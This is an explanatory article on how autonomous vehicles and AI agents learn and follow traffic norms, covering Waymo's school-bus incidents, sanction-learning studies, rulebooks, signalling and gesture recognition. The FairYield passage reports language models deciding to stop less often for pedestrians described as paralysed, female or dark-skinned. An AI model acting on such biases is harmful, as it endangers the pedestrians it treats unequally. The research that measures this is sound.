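The newcomers still couldn't separate the rule from personal habits. If the rule was to include a smiley face, but one member also wrote in lowercase and another liked exclamation marks, newcomers tended to copy all three. The newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Paying attention to refusals reduced the copying but didn't stop it, even though the group never shut out a member for lacking another member's habit.

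Making the habits a handicap didn't help either. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that used up words, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the editing step, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Children copy pointless actions too, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside for them. The newcomer was a small model, with 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one that deliberately tried leaving habits out might do better. A robotaxi with the same weakness might learn to let others merge and also to drift towards the kerb, because the drivers it watched happened to do both.

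### What an agent could learn from a honk

The methods need very different amounts of experience, largely because the researchers gave the agents very different starting points.

| Study | What the agent starts with | Experience | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A shared record of sanctions, but no skills | 50 million steps, after which the classifier stays fixed | Settling on a useless norm |
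| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | 68 candidate rules and a model of its surroundings | 300 steps | Believing in rules nobody follows |
| Sarkar and colleagues | A language model, named authorities and spoken criticism | 4–8 rounds | Obeying a powerless authority when few people object |
| Wynn and colleagues | A language model and unexplained refusals | A memory of ten discussions | Copying personal habits along with the rule |

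Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn to see, move and find food as well as learn the norm, so a car that can already drive wouldn't need 50 million steps to learn which driver waits on a hill. But it wouldn't have a complete list of candidate rules. The groups in these experiments were also all software, and people don't punish as consistently as programs do.

Sanctions on the road are also rare, brief and ambiguous. Vinitsky and colleagues use honking to illustrate their method, and acknowledge that drivers also honk to warn of danger. Their method counts every moment when a driver could honk but doesn't as approval, though the driver may be tired, polite or looking the other way. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that customs about punishment, which it calls *metanorms*, vary substantially between societies. A car that has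 learned what a honk means in one city may therefore misread it in another.

The hill example gives a rough idea of how slowly an agent would learn from honks alone. If drivers honk at 10% of those who break the rule by going first, but would honk at only 2% of them if there were no such rule, an agent that ignored everything else would have to see about 70 drivers go first, on average, to move from 5% to 95% belief in the rule. If only one driver in 20 breaks the rule, seeing that many would take about 1,400 encounters. An agent that watches who waits might need only three to seven encounters.

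A large fleet could collect 1,400 encounters quickly by pooling what its cars record, much like the shared record in Vinitsky and colleagues' games. The cars would still have to work out who was honking at whom, and why. It may be more practical to infer likely rules from what drivers do, then use the occasional honk to check which of those rules people care about. Drivers may wait because they are obliged to or because they are cautious, and a honk at someone who didn't wait helps tell the two apart.

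People, too, seem to respond better when they know what a punishment is for. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment with and without a message about the norm in a laboratory game where people contribute to a common pot, and found that punishment increases cooperation when combined with such a message. A honk comes with no message, so even a human driver may not know what it was for.

Drivers also honk at people who are doing nothing wrong. If drivers behind a robotaxi regularly honk because it keeps to 30mph, an agent that learns from sanctions will conclude that it should speed up, and these methods give it no way to judge whether that norm is worth following.

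## Deciding which human practices to copy

Drivers who honk at a robotaxi for keeping to 30mph want it to speed up, but that doesn't settle whether it should. What people commonly do, what they approve of, what the law requires and what is fair can all differ, and recordings of traffic mainly show what people do.

Stopping in a bike lane is an everyday example. Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Turn San Francisco Bike Lanes Into Drop-Off Zones* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars sometimes sat in the city's protected bike lanes for minutes, while cyclists swerved into traffic to get around them. Human drivers stop in bike lanes too, so an agent that imitated recorded drop-offs would probably learn to do the same. Passengers may well approve, but cyclists object, and the city's guidance tells ride-hail vehicles to use loading zones. An agent that learned from honks would get little feedback from cyclists,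 because few bicycles have horns.

Drivers in Britain speed roughly as much as they think is acceptable, even though speeding is illegal. But a child waiting to cross the road has more to lose from speeding than the drivers do, and has no say in what they accept.

### A school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is looking into several cases in which Waymo's cars didn't. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m.:

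1. A westbound bus stopped to pick up children on an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
2. A Waymo with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo's.
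6. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The robotaxi at first behaved better than the drivers around it, but moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates what is known, because the NTSB hasn't yet determined a cause and its investigation was still open in September 2026.

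An agent that learned rules only from other drivers' behaviour could wrongly conclude that a real rule doesn't exist. In the earlier example of the narrow hill, each driver who ignored a supposed rule cut the odds that the rule existed by a factor of about 7.4. If an agent used the same figure here and started out 95% sure that drivers must stop for school buses, it would be less than 1% sure after watching four cars go past one.

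One bus stop is a tiny sample. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district reported thousands of violations for passing stopped school buses during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. The count leaves out everyone who stopped, so it doesn't show that passing the bus is normal practice. But that many violations would put plenty of bad examples into any recording of Austin's traffic.

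Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software feature that kept its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In the autumn of 2025, after an update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove past. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. It recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, and the fix stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of a school bus's way over staying stopped for it.

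Every affected car had the fix by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January incident. Putting the two requirements in the right order couldn't help if the car had wrong information about whether the bus's signals were on.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, had opened its own inquiry in October 2025. NHTSA considered other incidents likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. As a simpler remedy, Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations, asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so.

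In November 2026, NHTSA replaced that inquiry with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer, so this is less damning than it sounds, but it does show that the fix didn't end the problem. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

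### Who gets to cross

Some human practices are unfair even though each driver's behavior looks ordinary. In a 2015 study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, American drivers were less likely to yield to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross than White pedestrians. The drivers may not have realized they were treating anyone differently. Other experiments found that drivers yield more often to pedestrians who smile.

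*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models have similar biases. Its benchmark, FairYield, uses images taken by cars on real roads. To test language models, the researchers chose images in which a pedestrian close to the car was about to step out, and had another model describe each one in words. They removed anything about who the pedestrian was, which left 3,157 descriptions. Then they added one characteristic at a time, such as "female", "elderly" or "blind", and asked the language models whether the car should stop. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the answers must come from the added words.

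The answer from GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Mistral was almost always that the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, had a median stop rate of about 70% across pedestrian groups. Its rate was 92% for pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61% for those described as female and 10% for those described as paralysed.

Qwen-3 stopped less often for people described as paralysed, as nonspeaking or as having ADHD. An assumption that a paralysed person wasn't about to walk into the road might explain the first result, but not the other two. All four models stopped less often for the "paralysed" group, though the gap was usually much smaller than Qwen-3's. Llama, for example, stopped 95% of the time for this group, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability label.

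The researchers also tested models that take images as input. They couldn't photograph the same street with different people in it, so each model had to classify the pedestrian's characteristics and decide separately whether to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classed as having fair white skin and none of those it classed as having dark skin. This resembles the bias in the American study, but the evidence is weaker than in the text test. As Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge, if a model makes a particular classification mostly on busy streets, the street may be affecting its decision.

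The models' biases didn't all match human ones, or each other. Qwen-3 stopped less often for women than for men, while Mistral and Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women. A developer therefore can't assume that correcting for a known human bias makes a model fair.

FairYield doesn't show how any deployed robotaxi treats pedestrians. The models gave a yes-or-no answer about a single moment, whereas a car tracks a person's movement and can slow down before it decides to stop. Most of the models were also small. A planner that receives only people's positions and speeds couldn't react to the word "paralysed", though such words can appear without being requested, as when the model that described the images mentioned gender in about 8% of cases.

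A good score wouldn't show that a vehicle is unbiased either, because bias can enter earlier if the software that detects pedestrians misses some groups more often. A more direct test would be to repeat the street experiments with robotaxis, sending matched pedestrians to the same crossing and timing how long each one waits.

### Putting requirements in order

Once designers have decided which practices and laws a car should respect, they need to decide what it should do when two of them conflict. For example, a delivery van may have stopped in the car's lane on a two-way road, so that the car can get past only by crossing a solid white line.

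One approach is to translate traffic law into conditions that software can check. In Britain, Rule 129 of the Highway Code forbids crossing a double white line when the nearer line is solid, with a few exceptions. If the road is clear, a driver may cross when necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10mph or less. Software can easily check a vehicle's speed, but it is harder to judge whether crossing is necessary. For example, a car that took the exception literally might overtake a queue of vehicles stopped at a red light.

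"Clear" also has to be defined as a distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, gives a way to calculate it. The model defines a safe gap as one in which both vehicles can stop in time, even if each speeds up for a moment before braking. Suppose the car passes the van at 5 metres a second while another car approaches at 13 (about 29mph), and both take one second to react, speeding up by 2 metres a second during that second.

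- **The passing car** covers 6 metres while reacting. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 6 to stop.
- **The oncoming car** covers 14 metres while reacting. It is in its proper lane, so the model assumes gentler braking, say 3 metres per second squared, which takes another 37.5 metres.

The gap must therefore never fall below about 64 metres. If getting past the van takes four seconds, the two cars will close by 72 metres, so the passing car should pull out only if it has about 136 metres of clear road. If designers assume that the oncoming driver will brake twice as hard, the required distance drops to about 117 metres. How cautious the car is depends on the numbers people put into the formula.

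It also doesn't determine whether the car should cross the line at all. To decide that, the designers need to rank their requirements. Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a *rulebook* scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates that rule, and the designers rank some rules above others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less.

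Here are invented scores for the blocked lane, with an oncoming car 86 metres away:

| Plan | Shortfall in the safe gap | Distance driven across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 m | 0 m | 600 s |
| Pull out at once | 50 m | 20 m | 0 s |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then pull out | 0 m | 20 m | 8 s |

If keeping a safe gap ranks first, staying off the solid line second and avoiding delay last, the car waits behind the van for ten minutes. If avoiding delay ranks above staying off the line, the car pulls out after eight seconds, but it would also cross a solid line anywhere else to save one second. If the designers leave those two unranked, the rulebook still forbids pulling out at once but allows the car either to wait ten minutes or to pull out after eight seconds.

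The better solution is probably to build the legal exception into the rule about the line. Going round the van when the road is clear then doesn't break the rule, so the third plan wins even if obeying that rule ranks above avoiding delay.

A single reward, as used in reinforcement learning, would instead add everything up. Suppose each metre missing from the safe gap counts as much as 5 seconds of delay, and each metre across the line as much as 1 second. Pulling out at once then has a penalty of 270, and waiting has a penalty of 600. The third plan is still the best, with a penalty of 28, but if traffic is so heavy that no safe gap ever comes, pulling out in front of someone will eventually have a lower penalty than waiting. Writing the requirements down as a strict ranking prevents this, because no amount of delay can then outweigh the safe gap.

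Waymo's recall shows that companies face such conflicts in practice. Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible requirement, and the feature caused no such trouble until the software's predictions changed. A developer therefore has to retest the ranking whenever another part of the system changes, even if the rules stay the same.

### How much latitude a machine should have

Human drivers often bend rules, and some of this helps everyone. A car that never crossed a solid line could trap a whole street behind a parked van. People also expect some rule-bending, so a car that does none may surprise them. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California's regulator from 2018 to 2022, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This is consistent with the cars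 braking unexpectedly, but the figure alone doesn't show why they stopped. Waymo has since made its cars more assertive.

The first argument against giving self-driving cars the same latitude as human drivers is scale. A driver who passes a school bus makes one bad decision, but a faulty update can give thousands of cars the same fault within weeks. Many of the reasons for tolerating human lapses also don't apply to software. People misjudge their speed, get tired or run late. A car can hold 30mph exactly, and the one in Austin had no passengers who might have been running late.

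Waymo pointed out in its recall report that no collisions had occurred and that the cars' sensors were working normally as they passed the school buses. This is a serious argument, since the law is meant to protect children and a car that sees well in every direction may endanger them less than a distracted driver would. But Waymo also accepted that driving past could be riskier than staying put. Children learn that traffic stops when the stop arm comes out, and they can't tell which cars have sensors good enough to pass safely.

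*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument against copying people. It argues that appropriate behavior depends on the relationship. A boss may give an employee orders, for instance, but not the other way around. So designers shouldn't assume that a norm between two people still holds when an AI system replaces one of them. The system may not get tired or have any experiences, and a company shapes how it behaves.

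Earp and colleagues write about conversational AI, but their idea also applies fairly well to traffic. Two drivers at a merge are strangers with equal standing, and either might need a favour from the other tomorrow. When a driver forgives a stranger for pushing in, part of the reason may be that they have done it themselves. A robotaxi has a paying passenger and an owner with a commercial interest in quick trips, so when it pushes in, a business benefits and a stranger loses out. This reasoning could also justify asking more of robotaxis than of people, such as always leaving a gap. It leaves open how much more to ask, and a car that gives way to everyone has its own problems.

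Some of the extra strictness towards robotaxis may have more to do with political resistance than with ethics. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, points out that governments find it easier to impose strict rules on a few fleet owners than on the over 90% of American households that have a vehicle. The article cites a federal advisory committee that wanted the same standards for human driving but recognised that this might not be politically viable.

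Asking who bears the risk helps in these two cases. When a car crosses the line to pass a van after the oncoming traffic has gone, nobody is worse off and the drivers behind the car benefit. Passing a stopped school bus saves the car some time, but the children bear the risk. Speeding is more like passing the bus, even when most drivers accept it, because many of the people it endangers aren't driving. A car that keeps to the limit may annoy the drivers behind, but they can cope with slower vehicles, as they do with lorries on a motorway.

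### Who answers for a driverless car

A human driver who breaks the rules can be fined and eventually lose their licence, but a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees a driverless car commit a traffic violation has been able to issue a *notice of noncompliance* to its manufacturer. The *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives the company 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car was putting people at risk. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

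The violation itself carries no set penalty. According to the State Assembly's paper, it is also unclear what the DMV will do with a notice, and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore depends largely on companies to report their own violations.

Fines might not change much anyway. Driverless cars already get parking tickets. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo got 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025, up from 589 the year before, and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. Waymo's service grew a lot over that time, so its cars may not have been parking any worse. The fines came to nearly $1 million, or roughly $120 a ticket, which a large company can treat as a running cost.

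Restrictions on where and when the cars may drive are harder to absorb. Until this year, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it did so to just two companies. One was Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in 2023 after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced more options, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions.

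The rules also cover remote assistants, who must have training and a driving licence, which can be foreign. These rules matter in cases like the one in Austin, where the assistant gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it. A parent at the bus stop has no way to know whether the car or the assistant made the mistake. Holding the company responsible for both avoids having to decide, and only the company can change the software and retrain the staff.

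In November 2026, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the DMV had barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had driven through construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The pause included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority.

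## Signalling intentions and reading people's signals

Drivers and pedestrians signal to each other mainly by how they move. A driver who brakes early for someone at the kerb shows that they intend to wait, and stopping a few metres short leaves the person room to walk. Creeping forward usually means the driver wants to go first. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, describes how road users combine movements like these to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

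One movement can mean several things. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All* that a car slowing down may be giving way, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do. People can usually tell which from what the driver does next, so an automated car can cause trouble if its next move doesn't fit with the slowing down.

### How a stop goes wrong

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while testing self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one encounter with a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them for 11 seconds. The family starts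 to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger then shouts an apology through the window, explaining that the car is driving itself.

The adults seem to have taken the slowing as an offer to let them cross and waved the car on, then taken its stop as a second offer and accepted. The software may simply have detected people near the road, waited, and classified them as not crossing because they stood still. Either driving on when the adults waved or staying stopped until the family had crossed would have worked.

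These videos can't show how often such things happen, because enthusiasts choose what to upload and robotaxis have improved since 2023. But the encounter shows why stopping isn't always a safe default. Hannah Pelikan, who films people's encounters with self-driving shuttle buses, makes a similar point in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). She argues that when people make room for a vehicle, it should go promptly.

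### Legible motion

Anca Dragan and colleagues gave roboticists a way to measure how clearly a movement conveys its goal in 2013. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. Efficient motion takes the cheapest route, which is what an observer would expect if they *already* knew the goal. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that legible motion typically exaggerates the movement towards the goal. In words, the formula is:

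legibility = average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with earlier moments counting more

To calculate that probability, Dragan and colleagues assume that the observer expects the robot to move fairly efficiently. The more of a detour the robot's path so far would be on the way to a goal, the less likely that goal becomes. If two goals were equally likely at the start and their detours differ by *d*, the goal with the smaller detour is *e* to the power *d* times as likely as the other.

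For example, suppose a delivery robot is heading towards a pedestrian and plans to pass on the left. If it goes straight ahead until it has to turn, the pedestrian might put the chance of "left" at 50%, 55%, 70% and 95% over four seconds. The robot's legibility is the average of these, weighted by 4, 3, 2 and 1, which is 60%. If the robot instead swings left at once, its path might be a detour of 0.1 if it is heading for the left side and 1.2 if it is heading for the right. Left is then about three times as likely as right (*e* to the power 1.1), so its probability is 75%. If that rises to 90%, 97% and 99% over the next three seconds, the robot's legibility is 86%.

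Legibility differs from the low entropy that Yang and colleagues look for, because an observer can be very sure of the wrong goal. Legibility also depends on where the observer is standing. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a version that first projects the robot's path onto the observer's view. The observer's viewpoint matters for cars because a pedestrian looking at an approaching car will find a change in its speed harder to see than a change in its direction.

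Braking earlier is a sensible way to make a car's intentions easier to read, though the car takes longer to stop. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that approached at 30mph and stopped 3 metres from the pedestrian. When it started braking 43 metres away instead of 33, the pedestrian could see it slowing about three-quarters of a second sooner, but the car took three-quarters of a second longer to stop.

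### Lights, text, horns and radio

Besides signalling through its motion, a car can use lights or text on its exterior, which researchers call an *external human–machine interface*, or external display.

| Signal | Who can receive it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Motion alone | Anyone watching | Slowing has several possible meanings |
| Lights | Anyone in view | People have to know the code, and can't tell whom it addresses |
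| Text | Anyone close enough to read it | People may follow a message meant for someone else |
| Horn | Everyone in earshot | A warning can sound like a complaint |
| Radio message | Vehicles and devices with a suitable receiver | Most pedestrians get nothing |

Two robotaxis meeting at a narrow gap could use radio to agree on who goes first. Radio can also warn a car about something that only another vehicle can detect. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on cooperative driving and found that most testing was still in simulation, on curated benchmarks or offline.

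External displays have the most evidence from studies with people. Colley and colleagues had 40 people take the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality. The automated car had a band of light on all four sides that pulsed when it was giving way. In all three roles, people felt safer, trusted the car more and found the encounter less mentally demanding with the light than without it. One design may therefore work for all three kinds of road user. But the car always stopped, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when people trust a wrong signal.

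Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested whether people would trust a car's light signal even when it was wrong. Each of their 60 participants made 50 crossings in a room with a street projected around them. In the first 36, a bright light band came on 18 times, in most of the crossings where the car gave way and none where it didn't. Then the light came on but the car kept going at 30mph. Thirty-five per cent of participants walked into the road, although people almost never did so when the car kept going without a light. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the light meant the car was yielding, which probably increased their reliance on it, but a company would presumably tell the public the same thing.

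Some participants had always seen the light come on a second before the car began to brake, and others a second after. The two groups were about equally likely to walk out when the signal was false, so delaying the light until the car is visibly braking doesn't seem enough to prevent over-reliance.

### Who the message is for

A car's light signal can also be accurate but meant for someone else. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) put 30 people at a virtual kerb, with a queue at a red light just down the road. An approaching car slowed in every trial, but in six out of 30 trials it was only joining the queue. The car flashed its headlights, pulsed a light band or gave no signal, depending on the block of trials and regardless of why it slowed.

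Most people either crossed while the car was still far away or waited until it had nearly stopped. The informative crossings happened in between, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and people could not yet tell whether it would stop.

| Signal | Crossed in between when the car was yielding | Crossed in between when it was joining the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Light band | 21% | 7% |
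| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

People could partly tell the difference from the braking alone. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross in both cases, and led to more collisions than the light band. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although the Highway Code says not to. The light band was unfamiliar and had little effect. A familiar signal is more persuasive than a new one, so it can also do more harm when the car uses it carelessly. However, the participants became more cautious over time.

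Displays on several cars at once can also mislead pedestrians. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed a virtual four-lane road. Some cars showed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), while others described what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"). People were misled mainly by a car that was yielding in another lane, and instructions misled them more often than descriptions did. More than three-quarters of the participants worked in or researched transport, so the general public might do worse.

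People spent longer looking at descriptions, such as "Braking", and found them more mentally demanding. Describing the car still seems the better choice on a road with several lanes, because the description is true for everyone who reads it, while "Walk" may be dangerous advice for someone who also has to cross in front of a second car.

People also manage when a car has no display. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat, and the car drove past 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Those who met the car reported seeing no driver, yet they generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The study was small and the car moved slowly, but the results suggest that a badly timed movement bothers people more than not seeing a driver's face.

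### Reading a wave, a glance or a police officer

Pedestrians rarely make deliberate gestures. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites research in which pedestrians moved their head or eyes before almost 90% of crossings but made an explicit gesture in fewer than 2%. It also cites a virtual-reality study in which people gestured in 70% of encounters with automated vehicles, so people may gesture more to robotaxis than to human drivers. Gestures matter most when the usual rules don't settle what to do, as with the family at the kerb.

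Mahdi and colleagues trained software to classify gestures from the position and movement of a pedestrian's joints. It sorted video clips into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture" with 87% accuracy. The hardest gestures to tell apart were "stop" and "thanks", since both can be a raised hand. The clips had been cropped to one person and trimmed to the gesture, which made the task much easier than it would be on a real street.

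People thank a driver after a favour, so a hand raised by someone already crossing in front of a stationary car is probably thanks. A moving car should treat a hand raised towards it as a signal to stop, because stopping unnecessarily would delay it by only a few seconds.

General-purpose models that take images have done worse with real footage. In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a gesture towards the vehicle in only 23 of 346 clips. Given still frames from those 23 clips, GPT-4o was wrong or unsure about 21. Most of the gestures were small and quick, such as a hand lifted at waist height or a wave from a hand holding a shopping bag. One supposed nod was so slight that the researcher who checked the clips couldn't find it either.

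AI models can recognise a gesture but still respond to it wrongly. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested models on photographs of six hand gestures, each paired with eight settings such as a busy road or a hospital ward. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common correct response for each gesture, regardless of setting, would have scored 62.5%. Telling the models which gesture it was barely helped, so most of the difficulty lay in connecting the gesture to the setting.

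The researchers decided the right answers themselves, and some are debatable. These scores are also weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

Police officers use a more fixed set of signals, which should make them easier to learn. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three models on acted traffic gestures. The models still scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The human baseline was only 0.70, so informal directing is evidently hard for people too.

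Software trained for the task does better. *GestureFuse* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached 88.8% accuracy at recognising eight traffic-control commands and the absence of a command. Always answering "none" would have scored about 62%, the share of test examples that contained no command. The system scored 82.1% on a measure that gives every command equal weight. It also uses video from after the moment it is classifying, which a car approaching an officer doesn't have yet. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes adding sound, which could let a car use an officer's whistle as well.

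Gaze is even harder for an automated car to use as a signal. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that knowing where pedestrians were looking improved predictions of whether they would cross. But the video was filmed from the pedestrians' own point of view, whereas a car's sensors have to detect gaze from across the street. A person who looks at a car may also not notice that it is moving.

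### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots move slowly enough that people can walk round them. Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti filmed such robots for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). Most passers-by gave them little or no attention. The robots got through largely because people adjusted to them, often so slightly that it was easy to miss.

A robot's own records are a poor guide to how well it signals, because a trip with no stops looks like good navigation in the log even if a dozen people stepped aside to make it possible. A developer would have to film the people as well as the robot to find out who gave way.

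### Signs that signalling has failed

Some failures are easy to recognise from outside. Brown told Stockholm University that self-driving cars at four-way junctions in the United States stop, take a long time to decide, then sometimes start at the same moment as another car and stop again. Other drivers can't tell whether the car is going. Developers could search their recordings for this pattern and for a few others:

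- both sides stand still although nothing is blocking either of them;
- someone waves a car on more than once;
- a pedestrian steps into the road and then back onto the kerb.

None of these has to end in a collision, so a count of crashes would miss them all.

Two cars are especially likely to start together when they run the same software, because they may wait for exactly the same time. Adding randomness helps. If each car goes with a probability of one half at each attempt, exactly one will go on half of the attempts, and only one standoff in eight will last beyond three attempts. Random starts would add to the confusion with a pedestrian, however. After a failed start, the car should stay still long enough for her to see that it is waiting, and keep waiting while she crosses.

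## Choosing how readily to yield

A robotaxi that waits for everyone rarely hurts anybody, but it holds up the traffic behind it, and people who regularly encounter it may learn that they can cut in. One that doesn't give up its turn keeps moving, but it can frighten people or injure someone who misjudges it. Either approach carries risks for passengers, and a car that stops for anybody can delay or trap them. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that vandals had left one Waymo passenger helpless and in danger.

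Designers can build this trade-off into the objective that a car's planner optimises. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) adds a *courtesy* term, which measures how much worse off the car's behaviour leaves another driver. Suppose a car can save 6 seconds by going ahead of another driver, who then has to wait 4 seconds longer. If the planner weighs the other driver's time equally with the car's, the car goes, because it saves more time than the other driver loses. If the other driver's time counts double, the 4 seconds count as 8 and the car yields. In simulation, courteous cars left more space when they merged in front of a human driver. This calculation covers only one encounter and leaves out what the other driver will expect next time.

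### Why pedestrians might take over

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game of chicken to work out what people would learn from cars that always stop. The argument has four steps:

1. Pedestrians hold back, even where they have priority, partly because a driver might be drunk, distracted or reckless.
2. Automated cars obey the law and reliably stop if they have room to brake.
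3. Pedestrians will therefore step out whenever it suits them.
4. Automated cars will therefore be slow in busy city centres.

In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to a drive among unsupervised five-year-olds. In *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, from the mapping company HERE, Millard-Ball says the model is "certainly not a prediction". Robotaxis now carry enough people that we can check each step of the model against what has happened.

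Fear of a bad driver seems to hold people back. In Soni and Fox's experiment, the operator on board the vehicle had to make three emergency stops. Soni and Fox report that the pedestrians involved had been testing the operator on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without that safety feature. Three stops in 540 crossings is thin evidence, but these pedestrians described the same reasoning as Millard-Ball's first step. People also respond to who has priority. In Kalantari and colleagues' simulator, zebra markings made pedestrians much more likely to go first.

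Automated cars are good at not hitting people, but that isn't the same as giving way to them. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Waymo estimates that up to the end of 2025 its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars still need room to brake. In January 2026 a child stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo slowed from about 17mph to under 6mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported Waymo's claim, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14mph.

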